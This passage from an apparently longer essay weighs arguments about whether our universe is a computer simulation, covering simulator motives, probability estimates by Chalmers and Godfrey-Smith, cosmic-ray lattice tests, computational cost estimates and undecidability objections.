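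Fear might discourage simulations better than ethics, because it would also restrain the unscrupulous. Harris argues that a civilisation unsure whether it is simulated has a strong reason not to simulate conscious beings. Those beings may run simulations of their own, and their sims may do the same, until the load is too great for the computers in the base universe. The whole stack could then fail, or simulators lower down might notice the danger and shut off any world that had started simulating. Harris argues that each civilisation therefore protects itself by holding back, whatever the others do, unlike with climate change, where each country gains by letting others make the sacrifice.

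This is a much better case for Bostrom's second alternative than Randall's, since it explains why very different civilisations would all behave alike. But it seems to weaken as more civilisations accept it. If almost all of them refrain from running simulations, almost nobody is simulated, and a civilisation that works this out has little reason to fear running its own. Harris notes that the philosopher Preston Greene has described this kind of instability. Almost every civilisation would also have to be persuaded, because a few reckless ones in the base universe, where nobody could switch them off, could produce a great many sims.

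### Godfrey-Smith and Chalmers

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith later raised Randall's question again and better explained why it matters. *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (Godfrey-Smith, 2023) says that the argument is supposed to start from our own picture of the world, including what physics allows and what intelligent agents are likely to want, and use it to show why most minds like ours would be in simulations. If the defender has to say "who knows why they'd do it?" at the crucial step, the argument loses much of its force, because it no longer draws on anything we believe.

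Godfrey-Smith then goes through the likely motives. He asks why researchers would simulate a whole world rather than something very local in space and time, and he thinks doing it for recreation would be rather sadistic. An economic motive like the one in *The Matrix*, where machines use people as a power supply, makes no sense, because the machines would have to feed the people more energy than they got back. He also thinks that experience probably depends on biological details of the brain. If so, software can't easily produce conscious people, and making them in large numbers would take a much stronger motive.

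In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) answers that people would create simulated universes for the reasons they run simulations now, such as science, engineering and prediction. Simulating many universes with different laws would help them understand what kinds of universe are possible. He accepts that ethics, expense or lack of interest could outweigh these reasons, but thinks they are at least positive reasons grounded in what we know.

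Others have proposed more specific motives. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* lists sociological research, strategic planning and an exotic form of tourism. In a 2025 forum post, *Our Reality*, James Miller and Alexey Turchin imagine a superintelligent AI that wants only to make paperclips. It simulates evolved species to learn what rival AIs they would build, so that it can trade with those rivals or avoid fighting them. This would give a higher being a reason to simulate us even if it found us uninteresting. In *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), the motive is to train minds for work in the real world, as engineers already do with simulations. The paper proposes this as a belief to instil in AI systems, not as evidence about our own situation.

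*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes "simulants", digital minds that humans might create to live out complex lives in virtual worlds for entertainment, art or research. It says we would most likely want them to be at least vaguely like us, but calls them highly speculative because they serve no obvious need and might be controversial.

These proposals explain why anyone would run simulations, but they do less to explain why the simulations would have to contain billions of conscious people. Harris suspects that simulators could get any strategic intelligence they wanted from simulations that need less computing, with shorter histories and nobody conscious in them. Schwitzgebel observes that we run many small simulations as games and scientific projects, and that our planet-sized ones, such as climate models, include people only as aggregates. However, he also describes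 a society that runs a million simulations of one person alone in a room and one simulation of a planet with a billion people. A randomly chosen simulated person is then a thousand times likelier to live on the planet, so most simulated people could live in whole-world simulations even if simulators rarely want to run them.

Chalmers's other reply is that Godfrey-Smith hasn't refuted the simulation argument, because he is only betting on particular sim blockers. They are that conscious humanlike sims are impossible, and that nonsims won't create many of them. Even a sceptic, Chalmers says, should give at least 10 per cent to the possibility that such sims can exist, and another 10 per cent to the possibility that nonsims make them in large numbers. If the two are independent, that leaves:

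0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

A 1 per cent chance that most humanlike beings are sims is, in his view, enough to take the hypothesis seriously.

Godfrey-Smith, in *Simulation Scenarios*, accepts the 10 per cent for conscious sims being possible but rejects the other figure. He thinks it "extremely unlikely" that anyone would create many billions of simulated people in enough detail to include all their hot showers and skateboard crashes. He adds "Not 10% or 1% unlikely", meaning a chance below 1 per cent. Multiplied by the 10 per cent, that puts the combined chance below 0.1 per cent. He also says that feasibility and motive are connected, because the harder the project is, the more committed the simulators must be.

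Neither of them can measure the probability they disagree about, and small changes in it account for most of the range in the published estimates. In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers put the chance that we are in a simulation at "at least 25 percent or so", which is the result of giving each of the two possibilities 50 per cent. Schwitzgebel puts it at about 0.1 to 1 per cent. Two guesses of 10 per cent would give the top of that range, and guesses of 10 per cent and 1 per cent would give the bottom. If "effectively zero" means one in a million, someone who gave conscious sims the same 10 per cent would have to put the chance that anyone makes them in large numbers at one in 100,000, which is a very confident estimate of what beings nobody has met would want to do.

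## Whether a simulation could be detected, and whether it matters

Physicists might find evidence that the universe is a simulation, and Randall cared about the hypothesis only to the extent that they could. According to the American Museum of Natural History's transcript, she thought that "to first approximation we can't really distinguish it".

Randall also said that physicists never prove a theory but only rule theories out. A theory that passes every test may still rest on some deeper structure that would appear only in a more precise experiment. By this reasoning, nobody will ever know whether the universe is a simulation, just as nobody will ever know whether any physical theory is absolutely correct.

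### Why physicists can ignore a hidden computer

Randall relies on the idea of an effective theory, which describes a system at one scale and leaves out smaller details that make no measurable difference there. Her example was a thrown ball. It consists of atoms, which are mostly empty space, but a physicist who treats it as solid can still predict where it will land. Calculating that atom by atom would be impractical. She said the underlying layer is essential to what happens but "not necessarily essential to your description of what happened".

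A simulator's computer could be a layer of this kind. If it affects no measurement, adding it to a physical theory won't change the theory's predictions. Tegmark made a similar point about Super Mario, who might work out every rule of his game without learning whether it runs on a Mac or a Windows machine.

However, a layer that makes no difference to current experiments may affect future ones. Tegmark imagined someone 200 years ago wondering whether water came in tiny chunks, because a perfectly continuous liquid would be hard to simulate. That person could have predicted the jiggling of small particles in water, which later persuaded physicists that atoms exist. Randall's argument therefore justifies leaving an undetectable computer out of physics, but does not show that no such computer exists.

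Randall said she would be impressed by signs of a simulation, such as quantum entanglement, the linkage between separate particles, failing because the computer couldn't keep track of it. Another sign would be cosmic rays travelling at slightly different speeds depending on their energy or direction. She thought such tests were worth doing, but added that physicists test their laws anyway.

### The cosmic-ray test

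The cosmic-ray idea came from Davoudi's own work. Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, start from the way physicists simulate the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. These simulations replace continuous space and time with a grid of points, and the simulated regions are only a few femtometres (10^-15 metres) wide. The computation required grows roughly as L^5/b^6, where L is the width of the region and b is the spacing of the grid. Doubling the width takes 32 times as much computation, and halving the spacing takes 64 times as much. The three physicists suppose that computers keep improving until someone can simulate a universe this way, using a cubic grid and the simplest current methods, and ask what its inhabitants could notice.

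One consequence is a maximum energy. The more energy a particle has, the shorter its wavelength, and a grid cannot represent waves much shorter than the distance between its points. In the units particle physicists use, the limit is roughly:

E_max ~ 1/b

Cosmic rays reach energies of around 10^11 GeV, where 1 GeV is about the energy in a proton's mass. If we are on such a grid, its spacing can be at most about 10^-12 femtometres, or 10^-27 metres, because a coarser grid would not allow these energies. Precision measurements of electrons and atoms gave a limit about 250 times weaker.

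Cosmic rays do seem to thin out near that energy, but physicists have an ordinary explanation. Protons above a certain energy lose some of it by colliding with the faint microwave radiation that fills space. Beane and colleagues put this cut-off at about 6 × 10^20 electronvolts (6 × 10^11 GeV), while *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, gives 5 × 10^19 electronvolts (5 × 10^10 GeV). The rounded figure of 10^11 GeV falls between them.

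A cut-off alone therefore doesn't reveal a grid, but the directions the rays arrive from might. On a cubic grid, the relation between a particle's energy and momentum would depend on its direction, for example whether it moved along a cube's edge or its diagonal. If the grid caused the cut-off, the most energetic cosmic rays would arrive in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. But if the grid spacing were much smaller than 10^-12 femtometres, the microwave radiation would remove these rays first and hide the pattern.

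Researchers were still using this analysis in 2025 and 2026. Vazza (2025) quotes the 2012 bound in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, and *The Search for Technosignatures* describes a direction-dependent cut-off as something astronomers could look for.

Chalmers told Davoudi that a grid would support only the computational hypothesis, and Randall said it is an open question whether space is discrete at very small scales. Chalmers also argued that nobody could prove we are not in a simulation, because "any evidence that we could ever get could be simulated". But he said that if the stars rearranged themselves into a message announcing the simulation, we would have a pretty good reason to believe it.

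He is right that no observation could exclude every simulation, but some can exclude particular kinds. The cosmic-ray limit counts against any cubic grid coarser than 10^-27 metres, unless the simulators are faking the data. Randall expects no more than that from tests of any theory.

But the test looks for an unlikely kind of simulation. Beane and colleagues concede that probably only the very earliest universe simulations would use such crude methods, and that better ones would hide many of the signs. Bostrom calls a uniform grid across the observable universe "wildly computationally profligate". At the largest spacing consistent with cosmic-ray observations, such a grid would need more than 10^161 points. The planet-sized computer in his 2003 paper performs 10^42 operations a second, so it would take about 10^119 seconds to visit each point once, whereas the universe is less than 10^18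 seconds old.

Tegmark suggested a different test. If scientists tried to describe consciousness mathematically, failed, and understood why, that would be "Death to the simulation hypothesis". Randall asked how anyone could show that something has no mathematical description, rather than that they had the wrong one. Her example was the physicist Lord Kelvin, who thought he knew the relevant laws and got the age of the Earth wrong, while Darwin came closer through observation. This seems a good answer, and it follows from her view that there could always be physical laws nobody has found yet.

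### Gates's error-correcting codes

Gates had found error-correcting codes in the equations of supersymmetry, a theory in which the known particles have undiscovered partners. This sounds like the sort of trace a programmer might leave. An error-correcting code adds extra digits to a message so that the receiver can find and repair mistakes. The simplest method is to send every digit three times and go with the majority. The codes Gates found, called Hamming codes, are more sophisticated.

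Randall replied that any universe that survives, simulated or not, needs some form of error correction, because otherwise mistakes would spread and end it. Gates agreed and said this was why he did not believe in simulations, although people assumed from his work that he did. Genetics was the only other place in nature where he had found scientists discussing such codes, and nobody concludes from DNA that life is a programmed simulation.

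Her reply is a little hasty. Living things need to copy their genes accurately, but it isn't obvious what would count as a mistake in the laws of physics, or why a stable universe would need a Hamming code in particular. Still, Gates's codes are weak evidence for a simulator even without her explanation. He said himself that they would become relevant to nature only if experiments confirmed supersymmetry. If the theory is wrong, the codes are just "an interesting mathematical fairytale".

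### What a simulation would cost

Randall also argued that "to simulate the universe, you need the computational power of the universe". Anyone with less has to use approximations and hide them from the inhabitants, and a test would look for the ones they failed to hide.

Vazza, an astrophysicist in Bologna, tried to calculate the cost. He takes the largest amount of information that physics allows inside a region, which is about one bit for each tiny patch of its surface, and multiplies it by the least energy needed to handle a bit. He considers three simulations:

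- **The visible universe in full detail.** The whole universe doesn't contain enough energy to store the data.
- **The Earth in full detail.** Setting up the simulation would take about as much energy as converting a whole globular cluster of stars into energy, and each further step would take roughly the same again.
- **The Earth in coarse detail.** Here the simulation has to be only fine enough to match experiments, including the detection of very energetic neutrinos that pass through the planet. Storing the data would take only the energy the Sun gives off in two minutes, but even a black hole used as a computer would need geological ages to simulate one second.

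These results support Randall if a simulation has to compute the whole Earth. Chalmers had already suggested at the museum that it doesn't have to. In what he called a "just-in-time simulation", the simulators might have begun with his childhood in Australia, added New York when he moved there, and filled in Pluto when a spacecraft reached it.

Bostrom makes the same reply to Vazza in his FAQ, and suggests that simulators could repair any inconsistency by editing people's memories or restarting from a saved point. He adds that even if complete simulations were possible, we would be unlikely to live in one, because the same computing power could run a far larger number of simplified ones. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal. Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an essay announcing a reply in that journal, praises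 Vazza's calculation but says it does not address Bostrom's basic premise.

Vazza anticipates part of this. He argues that a shared, consistent world soon requires a detailed model of the planet, because people do experiments on it. But he grants that simulators could produce fake data with little computation to keep astronomers busy. If they can fake what a telescope records, they could presumably also fake what a neutrino detector records, without computing the neutrino's whole journey through the Earth. The fake data would have to be consistent, which might be difficult, but his calculation doesn't measure how difficult.

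Davoudi pointed out another way a simulation might be feasible. The laws of our universe limit a computer's speed and memory, so we may never be able to simulate a universe like ours, but a universe with other laws might not have those limits. Vazza accepts this too. He varied six physical constants at random, each across 20 orders of magnitude, and found combinations that would let someone simulate the coarse Earth in real time on roughly the power of a nuclear reactor. But if the host universe has other laws, Bostrom again has no reason to expect many simulations, so the just-in-time reply, which works within the physics we know, supports his argument better.

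### Whether a computer could run our physics at all

Even a computer with unlimited power and memory could not fully simulate the universe if some part of nature cannot be computed. In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) claim to show from mathematical logic that some part cannot. They treat a final theory of physics as a set of axioms and mechanical rules for drawing conclusions. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They infer that no algorithm can produce certain physical facts, perhaps including the exact internal states of black holes. A simulation is an algorithm, so they conclude that the universe cannot be a simulation.

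It looks mistaken to conclude that the universe can't be simulated because some statements can't be proved. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, offers Conway's Game of Life as a counterexample. In the game, simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off according to their neighbours. No general method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down, but a laptop can still run the game because it can work out each step without knowing how the pattern ends. To rule out a simulation, Faizal and his co-authors would need to show that nature has to solve an unsolvable problem of this kind to get from one moment to the next. Redden says nobody has found a physical process that does. Tegmark made a similar point in 2016 when Gates brought up Gödel's theorem, suggesting that it reflects the limits of thinking beings rather than a defect in the universe.

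Even if our universe's physics were uncomputable, that would not rule out a simulation. In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, Aaronson asks why a larger universe with uncomputable physics of its own couldn't simulate ours.

Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, asks what follows if physics is computable. He proves that a universe containing a general-purpose computer with endlessly extendable memory can simulate any universe whose behaviour is computable. A universe that contains such a computer and is itself computable can therefore simulate itself, including the computer running the simulation. The proof uses a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene that allows a program to obtain and run its own code. The simulation would lag behind the original, so nobody could use it to see the future.

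This shows that part of a universe can in principle compute the whole, so Randall's remark about computational power is not logically necessary. But Wolpert does not claim that our universe meets his conditions, and he sets aside whether our physics would allow such a computer. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025), the work offers no experimental tests.

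### Whether it matters

An audience member asked whether we would view the universe differently if we knew it was simulated. Tegmark said he wouldn't, because people give the universe its meaning either way. Davoudi had said earlier that the idea doesn't change her daily work of discovering unknown laws, and that it would be wrong to focus on it much without evidence. Chalmers thinks a simulated world would be just as real, so he too thinks little would change, but he noted that there would also be a larger universe outside ours, which we might one day explore.

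Randall thought living in a simulation would feel different. She compared it to watching a basketball game that is already over, which is less interesting even if you don't know the score. The idea that the world is "preprogrammed" would disturb her.

Randall's comparison fits a recording better than a simulation. In simulations like Davoudi's, nobody knows beforehand what will emerge, so if we are in one, nobody yet knows how ours will turn out. Randall had said that only testing made the question interesting, but her reaction shows that it can matter to her for other reasons too.

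In 2017, the presenters at the Academy Awards announced the wrong winner for Best Picture, and some commentators joked that the simulation had gone wrong. Quartz asked Randall whether this had changed her mind. She replied by email that we cannot prove whether we live in a simulation, and that "there is no reason to believe that we do". People sometimes bring up the idea as a joke, she wrote, but sometimes it is "a way of abdicating responsibility", and it would be more fruitful to work on avoiding errors and improving the world.

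This partly answers the question she had raised at the museum about why so many people want the hypothesis to be true. It may well describe some of them, but their motives have no bearing on whether they are right. Her claim that there is no reason to believe the hypothesis matters more, and it doesn't follow from the lack of proof. Bostrom offers a reason that doesn't depend on detecting a simulation. His argument allows that simulated people may be unable to tell, and is based on what we know about computers and what advanced civilisations might do with them. Positing a perfectly hidden simulation doesn't help predict where a ball will land, but the people in one would still count towards the number who are simulated.

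Evidence can also bear indirectly on Bostrom's three alternatives. He says that if we discovered a danger that destroys practically every advanced civilisation, extinction would become the more likely alternative and we would have less reason to think we are simulated. If we ran ancestor simulations ourselves, we would have more reason to think so, as in Kipping's calculation, even if cosmic rays showed no trace of a grid.
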